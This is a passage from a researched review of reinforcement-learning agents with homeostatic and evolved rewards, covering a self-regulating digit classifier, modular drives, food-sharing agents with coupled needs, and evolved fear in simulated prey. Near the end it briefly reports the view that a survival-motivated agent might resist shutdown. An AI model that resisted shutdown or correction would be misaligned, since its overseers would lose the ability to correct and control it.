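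The experiments compared the homeostatic network with one with a constant learning rate and another whose rate wandered at random. Each comparison covered 20 runs, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which replaces MNIST's digits with ten kinds of clothing. When no labels were swapped, the homeostatic network did slightly worse than the constant-rate network. Its advantage was greatest at the highest rate, 500 swaps per epoch, where the constant-rate network's accuracy fell to near chance, which is 10 per cent with ten labels.

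An epoch is one pass through the training images. MNIST has 60,000 of them, so 500 swaps per epoch is one every 120 images. Each swap involves two of the ten labels, so a given shape keeps its label for five swaps on average. The network therefore trains on about 60 examples of the shape before its label changes again.

The simple averaging rule from the berry examples shows why a low learning rate fails here, although a neural network does not forget in exactly the same way. After 60 new examples, labels that no longer apply still carry 74 per cent of the weight in an estimate at a learning rate of 0.005, compared with about 5 per cent at 0.05.

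With the example settings, the homeostatic network makes only one or two decisions between swaps, and each can change its learning rate by at most 0.0005, so it cannot raise the rate sharply after one swap and lower it again afterwards. Over many decisions, though, it can gradually reach a rate that suits frequent change. Going from 0.005 to 0.05 takes 90 more increases than decreases, and a full epoch contains 600 decisions.

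Man and colleagues also alternated periods of few swaps with periods of many. No constant learning rate is ideal for both, because a rate high enough for frequent swaps makes the network discard useful knowledge when swaps are rare. The homeostatic network did better in these changing conditions too. In the 2022 abstract, they described its abilities there as superior. In the abstract for the later presentation of *Need is All You Need* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they called such learners "resilient" and claimed only that vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

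The small loss under stable conditions may come partly from how the network tests itself. The simulated versions train on the stored images and then classify the same images. A higher learning rate tends to fit recent examples more closely, even when it makes the network worse at recognising new ones, so the test may favour rates that are too high. If labels change every few minutes of training, the network needs a close fit to recent examples. Testing the two versions on images that neither had trained on would show how much this bias contributes to the loss.

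### Vulnerability or a better learning rate

Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network's vulnerability to the objects it classifies. They argue that accurate recognition matters to the network because it guides the choices that regulate its internal state. This is true only if misreading a digit harms the network in some way beyond the classification error.

In the pseudocode printed in *Need is All You Need*, the change applied to the network depends on the label it predicted, even if the prediction is wrong. Suppose the network needs a higher learning rate and misreads a 2 as a 7. If the effect depended on the actual digit, ingesting the 2 would lower the rate and make matters worse. Under the printed algorithm, the rate increases as it would have for a real 7.

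The rule also makes swapping the effects matter much less. When a 3 starts to count as an 8, the network at first still classifies it as a 3, so it still receives the effect of a 3. It receives the new effect only once it has learned the new label.

The digit therefore only suggests whether to try a higher or a lower rate. The ten digits are about equally common, so as long as the predictions are spread fairly evenly across them, about half the suggestions go each way, even if the network is guessing at random. Only the comparison of accuracies gives information about which change the network needs, so a coin toss should work almost as well as the digit.

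To test this directly, a control would keep the simulation and the comparison but choose at random whether to try a higher or a lower rate.

| Learner | What proposes a change in learning rate | Does the learner compare accuracies first? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | nothing | no |
| randomly wandering | chance | no |
| homeostatic | the predicted digit | yes |
| coin-toss control | chance | yes |

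The randomly wandering network shows that changing the learning rate is not enough by itself. But it differs from the homeostatic network in both the source of the proposals and the comparison of accuracies, so it cannot show which difference produced the gain. If the coin-toss network performed as well as the homeostatic one, the gain would come from the choice of learning rate, not from what the digits do to the network.

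A second control would make the vulnerability real by applying the effect of the true digit. The network would still decide on the basis of its prediction, but a misreading could now push its learning rate in the wrong direction. If errors fall evenly on the nine wrong labels, five of those labels belong to the opposite group, so the share of digits with the opposite effect from the one expected is

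(1 − accuracy) × 5/9

| Accuracy | Digits with the opposite effect |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 10% (chance) | 50% |

With 90 per cent accuracy in recognising digits, the network could regulate itself nearly as well as before. If accuracy fell to chance, an ingested digit would be as likely to move the learning rate the wrong way as the right way, and the network would lose control of its learning when rapid change made that control most useful. Poor learning would worsen recognition, which would worsen regulation and impair learning further. This is vulnerability in the stronger sense introduced earlier, and it might well reduce the advantage at 500 swaps per epoch. If the advantage survived, it would be much stronger evidence for Man and colleagues' explanation.

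The stakes in the published version are also limited because the network cannot die. Ten net reductions would take the example rate from 0.005 to zero and stop learning, but even this worst condition is reversible. The network could still classify images and simulate itself at a higher rate, so the next image it classified as a 5 or above could restart learning.

Machine learning already has many ways to adjust learning without giving objects any effect on the learner, but the 2022 experiments did not include the widely used *adaptive optimisers*. One of these, Adam, sets the size of each step using running averages of each connection's recent gradients and of their squares. It might not have outperformed the homeostatic design, because dividing by the recent size of the gradients prevents a burst of large errors from producing equally large steps. Richard Sutton described a method closer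 in purpose in 1992, in which a learner tunes a separate learning rate for each of its inputs, and tested it on a target that kept changing. Comparing the homeostatic design with methods of that kind would show whether it is a competitive way to handle concept shift. The coin-toss control would still be necessary to show whether vulnerability contributes to its performance.

A comparison with a constant rate tuned for each level of shift would also help. A rate of 0.005 is a poor choice when labels swap every 120 images, and a network with a constant rate of 0.05 might lose much less. This comparison would separate the benefit of having a suitable rate from the benefit of finding it during training. The alternating calm and stormy periods are better evidence for the second benefit, because the best rate changes between them.

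### Whether the network is maximising a reward

Man and colleagues distinguish their design from reward maximisation, including maximisation of homeostatic reward, because in their classifier a perception changes the network that perceives and learns. They describe the network as exposed to the consequences of its own "thoughts".

A reward of −10 marks an event as bad but does not usually make the agent a worse learner. Eating a digit, by contrast, changes how strongly the network responds to every later example, whether or not a reward marks the event as good or bad.

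The choice to ingest is harder to separate from reward. The network predicts the accuracy that each of its two options would bring and takes the one with the higher prediction. A reinforcement-learning agent would choose the same way if its reward were accuracy on the stored images and it looked only one decision ahead. The learning rate would then be part of the state the agent manages, as the energy store was in Yoshida's scheme. Accuracy also depends on the correct labels, which come from outside the network. After a swap, the experimenter's new labels determine which learning rate is best, and the network has no need of its own that could conflict with them.

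The network regulates itself, but according to its success at a task the experimenters set, which makes Man and Damasio's original question, "whose goals?", awkward to answer. A stronger case would need a learner whose internal state mattered to it apart from its score. Such a learner might, for example, refuse an object that improved its accuracy but endangered its ability to continue.

Later researchers have moved further from an external standard. In *Learning Beyond Optimization*, Ran (2026) argues that fixed objectives may become ill-defined for systems that must operate over long periods in changing circumstances, and proposes regulating learning by the health of the system's internal dynamics. In *Teleodynamic Learning*, Ter Horst and Zambrano (2026) treat learning as a process in which the system's internal resources limit the changes it can make. Both papers offer related ideas about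 how a learner might regulate itself, but neither supplies the missing controls for the digit classifier. Man has since worked on agents whose internal states are coupled to those of a partner.

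## Balancing several needs, and a partner's needs

Most of the bodies described so far had one need. An animal has to maintain its energy, water and temperature together, but it can only be in one place at a time. Its energy falls while it drinks, and it gets thirsty again while it walks to food.

Having several needs makes the learning problem much larger. An agent that distinguishes ten levels of energy has ten bodily conditions to learn about, while one that tracks four variables at ten levels each has 10,000. A neural network can apply some of what it learns in one condition to similar ones, but a single network still has to learn how every combination of deficits changes the value of every move. Exploration also gets harder. Yoshida and colleagues point out in their review that an agent that has just found water has to keep using it while it searches for food.

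Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, mention their earlier experiments with agents that had several drives. Agents that made long-term decisions balanced their needs, while those that made short-term decisions put one need first and did worse in the long run.

### One learner, or one for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of handling four needs. Their agent walks on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful at one point and scarcer further away. The four peaks form a square with sides of ten steps, and the agent starts in the middle. It sees how much of each resource lies on its own square and the eight around it, and senses its four internal levels. Each step adds the resources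 on the new square to those levels and subtracts 0.004 from each level. The resources never run out. All four levels start at 0.5 and have a setpoint of 5.

If each resource follows a standard bell curve, its best square supplies about 0.16 units per step, as much as the body uses in 40 steps. A walk round all four peaks also takes 40 steps, so an agent that knows where they are can easily keep its levels steady. Finding the peaks is the hard part, because the agent can see almost none of any resource from the middle of the grid.

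One design used a single deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each possible move, with a homeostatic reward based on all four deviations together. The other used four smaller networks, one for each need, each with a reward based on its own variable alone. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, and every network received the full set of inputs.

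The modular agent adds up the four networks' values for each move and takes the move with the highest total. The table shows how this could work for two needs.

| Move | Value for food | Value for water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| right | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| down | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent goes up, although neither network gives that move its highest value. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes a more general form of the same adding rule, in which each module can also have its own inputs and discount factor.

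Each agent learned during a single run of 30,000 steps, and Dulberg and colleagues measured its total deviation from the four setpoints over the second half of that run. They had tuned the discount factor for the single learner and then gave the modular agent the same settings, so any advantage from tuning went to the single learner.

The first experiment varied how long the agents explored. At the start of each run, the share of random moves fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over a period of 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with a longer period. The modular agent did about equally well however long the period was, and with almost no random moves it matched or beat the best single learners. Its levels also settled sooner, while the single learner's overshot at first.

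Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflicting needs make an agent explore even without random moves. If the agent heads for water because the water network's values are high, the food network learns about squares that its own values would not have led the agent to. They offer this as a hypothesis. The single learner also has some reason to move around, since its deficits change as it feeds.

In another experiment, the fourth level was fixed at 20 halfway through the run, far above anything the agents had experienced. The single learner lost control of its other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its own three steady.

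That failure may be due as much to the drive formula as to the number of learners. If the agent eats food that cuts a deficit from 3 to 2 while its other variables are at their setpoints, its drive falls from 9 to 4 and it earns a reward of 5. If one of those other variables is instead stuck 15 units above its setpoint, the combined drive falls only from 225.18 to 225.04, and the same meal gives a reward of 0.14. The stuck variable therefore removed about 97 per cent of the single learner's reward for meeting this need, but did not change the rewards of the three other modules.

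For the same reason, the two agents had somewhat different goals. The combined drive gives most weight to the largest deficit, while the four separate rewards add up to the fall in the sum of the squared deviations. Training one network on the sum of the four rewards would show how much of the advantage comes from having separate learners, but the 2022 comparison did not include this test.

The agent cannot die in the grid, so the experiment also doesn't show how well the adding rule keeps an agent alive. Three networks that each value a move at 2 outweigh a fourth that values a different move at 5, even if the agent will soon die unless the fourth network's need is met. Dulberg and colleagues propose another learner that would adjust the weight of each need as conditions change.

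*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) continued this work with simulations in various environments. Modular agents again explored without outside encouragement, coped with changes in their surroundings, and kept their bodies stable as the number of needs grew. According to the supporting analysis, these results came from exploration and a more efficient representation of the problem.

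### Behaviour that nobody rewards separately

Dulberg and colleagues' agents only had to choose a direction, but an agent with limbs also has to move them. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, let the agent control its motors directly and computed the reward only from its bodily state, without separate rewards for forward movement, balance or reaching food. The agent had to reach resources to lower its drive, so it learned to coordinate its whole body as a side effect of regulating its internal state.

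The same four researchers developed this approach in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), and a companion paper applied it to robots. Yoshida (2025) sorts the inputs of such an agent into interoception, exteroception (sensing the outside world) and proprioception (sensing the position and movement of its own body).

The 2021 experiments also compared several definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies. Defining reward as the fall in drive worked best, perhaps because it gives the learner better starting estimates. A body with many joints needs this help because it has to make many movements before it reaches any food.

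*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports a wider range of behaviour in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. A homeostatic agent whose reward depended only on the state of its body learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters.

Yoshida and colleagues describe the complexity of the reward as "outsourced" to the interaction between the body and the environment. The designer does not have to decide how many points a shelter is worth, but still decides whether enemies can reduce the agent's health, and so whether the agent has a reason to fight or hide. These behaviours emerge without separate rewards because the rules of the body and the world make them useful.

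Berto and colleagues simulated a robot that needed energy and could get it by visiting stations. In one version, they added a preference by having each station also give a fixed amount of "pleasure". The robot had no advance information about what any station offered. Pleasure changed behaviour most in robots that used energy slowly, which left more room for preferences that did not help them survive. Pleasure had no effect on behaviour when survival was at risk.

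### Sharing food with a partner

Another agent's needs can also compete with the agent's own. In 1997, Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man built a minimal version of this situation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the episode ends for both.

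A Possessor that regulates only its own energy should never share. Eating guarantees that its energy is high at the next step, while passing the food on leaves a 10 per cent chance that it falls. Yoshida and Man therefore compared four conditions:

- In the "none" condition, the Possessor senses and regulates only its own energy.
- In the "cognitive empathy" condition, it also sees the Partner's energy.
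- In the "affective empathy" condition, it doesn't see the Partner's energy, but its drive becomes its own drive plus half the Partner's.
- In the "full empathy" condition, it has both the sight and the coupling.

Over 20 runs per condition, the Possessor shared food reliably only with coupling. Without coupling, it rarely passed food, even when it could see the Partner's energy, and episodes stayed short. Both agents lived much longer when the Possessor was coupled, in tests of up to 2,000 steps. A coupled Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often and gave the Partner too much, while one that could see it was more likely to pass food when the Partner's energy was low.

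The size of the coupling explains the change. In this model, an agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low, a difference of about 2.94. The table shows the average immediate reward for a Possessor with high energy when the Partner's energy is low.

| Weight of the Partner's drive | Reward for eating | Reward for passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
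| 0.5 (used in the experiments) | 0 | +1.18 |

Based on immediate reward alone, sharing is better for the Possessor once the weight exceeds 0.1, which is the Possessor's own risk of falling. Seeing the Partner's energy doesn't change these figures. It only helps a Possessor that already has a reason to share do so at the right time.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to reach the Partner. In the other, two agents moved freely on a flat field, and each could eat or pass food. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move, and occasional accidents immediately reduced a healthy agent to that level. The other agent could save it by bringing food. In one recorded sequence, a coupled agent did this, and the rescued agent began to move again. Agents without coupling did not learn to help.

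All these agents received the Partner's energy directly from the simulation, which no animal could do. In the 2025 follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the Possessor instead received the Partner's outward expression, five numbers that a fixed neural network computes from an agent's energy. The Possessor trained a second network, the decoder, to estimate its own energy from its own expression, and then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five squares, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over 20 runs.

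| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| sees expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| sees decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| coupling, sees expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| coupling, sees decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its setpoint of 0 and never eats reaches the lethal level of −1 after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled Possessors were in effect letting it starve. Training the decoder clearly helped Possessors with both sight and coupling, but for those with coupling alone, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether training helped.

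The survival times with an untrained decoder surprised the experimenters, who suggest that continuous energy levels may be responsible. A random network's output can still rise and fall with the Partner's energy, so feeding the Partner might, by luck, change the reward in roughly the right direction. Luck would also explain why the results vary so much between runs.

The decoder works because both agents turn energy into expression in exactly the same way, so it would misread a partner whose body expressed hunger differently. The Possessor learns only how the Partner is doing. The experimenters decided in advance that the Partner's condition would matter to the Possessor, and they set this with the weight of 0.5.

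### From vulnerability to care

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that concern for others can grow out of an agent's own vulnerability. They start with an agent that is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, limbs or ability to choose. It can also enter states it can never recover from. To survive for long in a world it doesn't fully understand, the agent should keep many options open.

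They express this as *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens to it next. If four actions lead with certainty to four different states, empowerment over one step is 2 bits. Every action has the same result for a dead agent, so its empowerment is zero.

Other agents can widen or narrow these options, so an agent that depends on others for its own future has a practical reason to keep them alive and able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary between itself and the world, because it has imperfect control even over its own body. If another agent behaves reliably and in coordination with it, the vulnerable agent may come to treat the other as part of itself and protect it.

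They cite the food-sharing result as the most direct support for their account of care. But in these experiments, vulnerability was not enough to produce care. The Possessors without coupling had needs and could die, and many of them could see that the Partner was starving, but they did not share. Sharing appeared when the experimenters added the Partner's drive to the reward.

The Possessor's own needs may not have been necessary for sharing. The Partner's hunger affects the Possessor only through a term in the Possessor's reward, and does not drain its energy or slow its movements. A Possessor with no needs of its own, rewarded only for reducing the Partner's drive, should also pass food, and would have no reason to stop. A Possessor with its own needs gives something up by sharing, which makes the sharing resemble altruism, but the motive comes from the added reward term.

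De Waal's account of empathy proposed that animals may help others because their own welfare is tied to that of others. If natural selection created that tie, animals have a built-in coupling, as the agents in these experiments do. The experiments are therefore a reasonable model of how empathy works once it exists, but they don't show that a vulnerable agent will develop empathy by itself.

The practical part of the argument has not been tested fairly. The Possessor dies when the Partner does, so a Possessor that valued its own future would have a selfish reason to share. Homeostatic reward gives it almost none, because a well-fed agent is already at its setpoint and earns about nothing for each further step of life, the same as for death. With a reward of +1 per step alive and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, letting the Partner starve after about 20 steps would give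 a return of about 18, while keeping both alive could give nearly 100. An agent with that reward might well learn to share without any coupling, but neither paper tested one.

In the field with accidents, an agent also had a reason to keep its potential rescuer alive. But each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a rescue at the next accident is worth only about 5 per cent of a rescue now. Christov-Moore and colleagues base their argument on long horizons, but these agents gave little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps away.

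They also cite an experiment in which an agent seeks the greatest possible variety of future actions and states, and shares its environment with a "pet". The agent gives up some of its own freedom to let the pet move more, although it has no explicit goal of helping. This happens when the designer includes the pet's states in the agent's representation, so that the pet's movements add to the variety the agent seeks.

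Dependence can lead to the opposite of care when two agents compete for the same food. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may gain options in the short term by restricting others, but expect cooperation to do better over long periods in open-ended worlds. They also acknowledge that an agent motivated to survive might resist being shut down. They think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. The food-sharing experiments don't test this, because nobody in them tries to correct or stop an agent.

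An agent that cares for others only because it depends on them also protects only those who are useful to it. The Partner behind the mesh can't find food, rescue anyone or return a favour. If its death did not end the episode, even a Possessor with the longest possible horizon would have no practical reason to feed it, but a coupled Possessor would keep passing it food.

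## Letting evolution set the rewards

In the food-sharing experiments, the experimenters made the Partner's hunger matter to the Possessor by adding it to the reward. In animals, natural selection made food pleasant and injury painful. Simulations of evolved reward copy this process. Agents inherit reward weights and learn from them during their lives, while their energy or health determines which of them live long enough to pass those weights on. Unlike the Cyber Rodents, which inherited settings for how to learn, these agents also inherit what to like and dislike.

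This can work even if no agent values survival or reproduction. The Alignment Forum essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* similarly argues that evolution gave people various motivations rather than making reproduction their only explicit goal.

Letting evolution set the rewards matters most for things that kill. Unlike Yoshida's agents, an animal that eats a fatal meal has no later life in which to use what it learned. It can avoid a deadly thing only if it inherits the avoidance or learns from a sign that comes before death, such as the pain of a small dose. Natural selection can produce the avoidance or the capacity for pain. If animals with an inherited fear leave 2 per cent more offspring than the rest, their numbers relative to the rest grow about sevenfold in 100 generations, although none of them has learned from a death.

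### An inherited rating of good and bad

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network used what the agent sensed to rate its situation with a single number. The agent inherited this network, which stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the agent's moves, starting with inherited weights that learning then changed.

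After each move, the agent compares its new rating with the previous one:

reward = rating now − rating one step ago

The agent becomes more likely to repeat the move in a similar situation if the rating has risen, and less likely if it has fallen. This has the same form as homeostatic reward, except that an inherited rating replaces the designer's drive function. An agent whose evaluation network rates the sight of a carnivore low can learn to keep away before anything has bitten it, while one whose network rates that sight high will learn to approach.

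The original paper left out many settings, including the learning rates, and reported no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the original world on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. In their version, a move uses 0.3 units of energy and a plant restores up to 100, the most an agent can hold. A carnivore's attack or a collision with a wall removes a tenth of full health, and the agent dies when its energy or health reaches zero. Carnivores cannot see an agent in a tree. An agent needs at least 60 units of energy to reproduce, and reproducing uses 50.

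Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced longer-lived populations than either did alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated the comparison with 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| learning only | 1,015 |
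| random networks, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| random walk | 864 |
| evolution only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together did best again, but evolution added only about 60 steps to learning alone. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement. Trials of 2,000 steps probably leave too little time for selection to improve much, and an agent that cannot learn cannot correct a poor inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations with learning and evolution lasted 1,277 steps. Even those with learning alone lasted 1,149, so how the agents made decisions mattered more here than inheritance.

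Ackley and Littman also let one well-adapted population run for more than 3 million steps, far beyond their original time limit. They attributed its long success to the *Baldwin effect*, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. At first, agents may inherit only a high rating for plants and have to learn to approach them. Agents born with some tendency to approach plants spend less time learning and leave more offspring, so over many generations the learned behaviour becomes innate.

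The population eventually died out, which Ackley and Littman attributed to a side effect they called *shielding*. An agent that flees carnivores from birth hardly needs an evaluation network that rates carnivores as bad. Mutations can therefore reverse the rating with little immediate harm, and later generations inherit a reward for approaching carnivores. Their innate tendency to flee hides the fault until learning or further mutation weakens that tendency. An observer who saw only the fleeing would misjudge the reward, as with the foraging agent described earlier, which steered towards food it rated as bad. This one population shows that shielding can happen, but not how often it does.

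### Rewards that are wrong in useful ways

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that Ackley and Littman had made evaluation fairly easy, because their evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, the same two quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether evolution could produce a useful reward without such direct information.

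They used three abstract worlds, each with 16 numbered states and four actions. Being in a state added 1, 0 or −1 to an agent's fitness, which determined its chance of leaving offspring. The agent received the state's number in binary, but not the state's fitness value. In one design, an inherited network rated each new state, and a rating above one half trained the action network to repeat what it had just done. The table shows average fitness over ten runs, after 200 generations, for this design and for agents that could not learn. In a round of learning, the agent meets every state once.

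| World | No learning | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world, where no agent could average more than 0.75. Every mistake an agent makes while it learns counts against its fitness. Batali and Grundy suggest that learning is still worthwhile when it splits a hard problem into two easier ones. In small-world, evolution can find which states are good, and learning can find which actions lead to them. In the other two worlds, these two tasks are as hard as evolving the right action for each state directly.

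The Baldwin effect also appeared in small-world. In one run with a related design, agents from generation 400 did better before any learning than agents from generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning.

The evolved ratings were inaccurate. One small-world agent, for example, rated three neutral states almost as highly as the good ones. This helped it in state 12, where two of the four actions lead to a harmful state and the other two lead to neutral states 14 and 15. A network that rated only good states highly would discourage all four actions, so the agent would not settle on any of them. Because this agent's network overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there and avoided the harmful state. Batali and Grundy found such distortions in every simulation and saw no advantage in accuracy for its own sake.

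Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto put the point in general form in papers of 2009 and 2010. They start with a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, and a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate, they let agents learn from it and calculate the average fitness of their lives across a range of environments. The *optimal reward* is

r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(life of an agent that learns from r)

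Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, but it is not always the best. In one of Singh and colleagues' grid worlds, fitness counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The best rewards they found also depended on thirst, which has no direct effect on fitness, and agents that learned from them did better than agents rewarded with fitness alone. Such a reward guides the agent towards water before it has discovered that water makes eating possible. No reward could improve on fitness for an agent with unlimited time and ability to learn. The best reward therefore depends on the learner's limitations as well as on its body and its world. Singh and colleagues searched through the candidates directly and did not simulate births and deaths.

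### Prey, predators and four inherited weights

Kanagawa and Doya simulated births and deaths in a 2024 study with food but no predators. Each agent inherited weights that set its rewards for eating and for motor effort. The weights started at random values. The weight for eating evolved to be positive, but the weight for effort differed between populations. Some populations ended with a slight dislike of moving and others with a strong liking for it, which wasted energy. When the world also contained poor or poisonous food, the weights for those foods evolved less consistently than the weight for normal food.

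In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators and asked whether prey would evolve to fear them. Up to 450 prey and 50 predators move around a flat area. Each agent has 32 distance sensors covering the 120 degrees in front of it, and touch sensors all round. A prey gains 1 unit of energy by touching a piece of food with the front of its body. A predator that catches a prey gains 60 per cent of the prey's energy.

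At every step, each animal loses energy according to

energy spent = basic cost + movement cost × strength of the motor output

It dies if its energy falls below zero, and it also runs a small risk of death at every step. For prey, with E for energy and t for age in steps, the risk is

0.01 × [1 − 1 / (1 + 0.02 × exp(−0.2E))] + 0.0000002 × exp(0.000002t)

The part before the plus sign falls as energy rises, and the part after it grows with age. (The two parts have to be added, because multiplying them would make such deaths almost impossible with the published constants.) The chance of giving birth at each step is

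0.0004 / (1 + exp(10 − βE))

The paper's list of constants gives β as 0.1, which would put the midpoint of this curve at 100 units of energy. But according to its text, prey need 20 to 30 units to reproduce, which fits a β of 0.4. The table therefore uses 0.4 and shows what the formulas imply for a young prey whose energy stays constant.

| Energy | Chance of dying within 10,000 steps | Average births in 10,000 steps |
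|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 4% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.7% | 3.5 |

Prey usually hold between 10 and 20 units. A rise from 10 to 20 cuts the risk of death to about a seventh and multiplies the birth rate by almost 50, so selection strongly favours prey that find food.

None of this enters the reward. At each step, a prey or a predator receives

r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × s_prey + 0.1 × w_predator × s_predator

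Here n is the number of items the agent has just eaten, and s_prey and s_predator are the sensor readings for the nearest visible prey and predator, from 0 for nothing in view to 1 for contact. The four weights are inherited and can lie anywhere between −10 and 10. If a prey has a w_food of 10 and a w_predator of −5, eating one item gives a reward of 10, and each step with a predator reading of 0.6 gives −0.3, so about 33 such steps cancel out the meal. Kanagawa and Doya count a negative w_predator in prey as fear.

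A newborn appears close to its parent, and the birth fails if there is no free space there. It inherits the four weights, each with a random mutation, but nothing that its parent learned. Its neural network starts with random connections and learns through *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in steps of limited size. Even a newborn with a strong fear of predators therefore has to learn to flee, by finding out which motor commands take a predator out of view.

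### Fear, company and following the predator

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times with different random seeds, for 10.24 million steps each. The weight for eating rose towards its maximum in both species. Prey evolved a positive weight for effort and predators a negative one, which suits an animal that eats rarely and burns energy fast. Most prey evolved a strong reward for seeing other prey.

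Some lineages of prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators, which acts as fear, but more prey evolved a positive weight and followed predators around. Prey that liked the sight of predators were more likely to be caught from the front but less likely to be caught overall, because a predator cannot see prey following directly behind it. Prey cannot see behind themselves either, and fear works only when a predator is in view, so it does not protect them from an attack from behind.

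Prey with a positive reward weight for other prey were also less likely to be caught. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that groups protect their members and that newborns learn faster by following others. Lineages that feared predators almost always had a positive weight for other prey too, and many had branched off from lineages with positive weights for both prey and predators. Kanagawa and Doya concluded that in this setting, fear does not evolve without the reward for forming groups.

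Predation cannot account for all of this, because predators ate only about 1 per cent of the prey. Even prey that always escaped would gain little, whereas a few extra units of energy make a large difference to the number of offspring. The weights for seeing other animals may have spread mainly because they led prey to food or to open space. Kanagawa and Doya, for example, raise the possibility that a predator chasing other prey leads its followers towards food.

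They also varied how easily predators could catch prey by changing the angle covered by the predator's mouth. When the mouth was large, at 80 degrees instead of the usual 60, fear became stronger and more common, and prey evolved to move less. When it was small, at 40 degrees, prey evolved to dislike the sight of one another. The prey population averaged 308 with the small mouth, compared with 276 with the medium one and 263 with the large one, and in a crowded but safer world an animal gains by moving to where its offspring will have room. The paper also reports a negative weight for food with the small mouth, which is hard to reconcile with such a large population and may be a slip.

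In another experiment, the predators' reward weights stayed close to zero in every generation. These predators still learned, but they hunted badly and wasted energy because they got almost no reward for catching prey. Most of the prey evolved to fear them, more consistently than they feared competent predators. These prey also evolved to dislike one another's company. Fear can therefore evolve without a liking for groups, and Kanagawa and Doya limit their conclusion accordingly.

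Fear was strongest against the most dangerous predators in one comparison and most consistent against the least capable ones in the other. Both results make sense if selection favors fear according to how much avoidance improves a prey's prospects, rather than how dangerous the predator is. Larger mouths make meeting a predator more harmful. A clumsy predator is easy to avoid, so fear can be worthwhile even when the danger is modest. Prey also gain nothing by following a clumsy predator, because it does not lead them to food.

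### Deadly pitfalls that prey learned to like

To test whether the threat's movement mattered, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with pitfalls that stayed in one place for the whole run. Touching a pitfall removed 50 units of energy, enough to kill prey that held 10 to 20. Agents inherited a reward weight for seeing pitfalls, which could evolve to be positive or negative.

More than 80 per cent of the agents died in pitfalls, yet no fear of pitfalls evolved. The reward weight for seeing pitfalls became positive, so agents found the sight rewarding, and those with higher weights had more offspring. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to food building up near the pitfalls. Food appears evenly across the area, but agents crowd into the parts without pitfalls and eat the food there, which leaves more for agents that venture close to the pitfalls.

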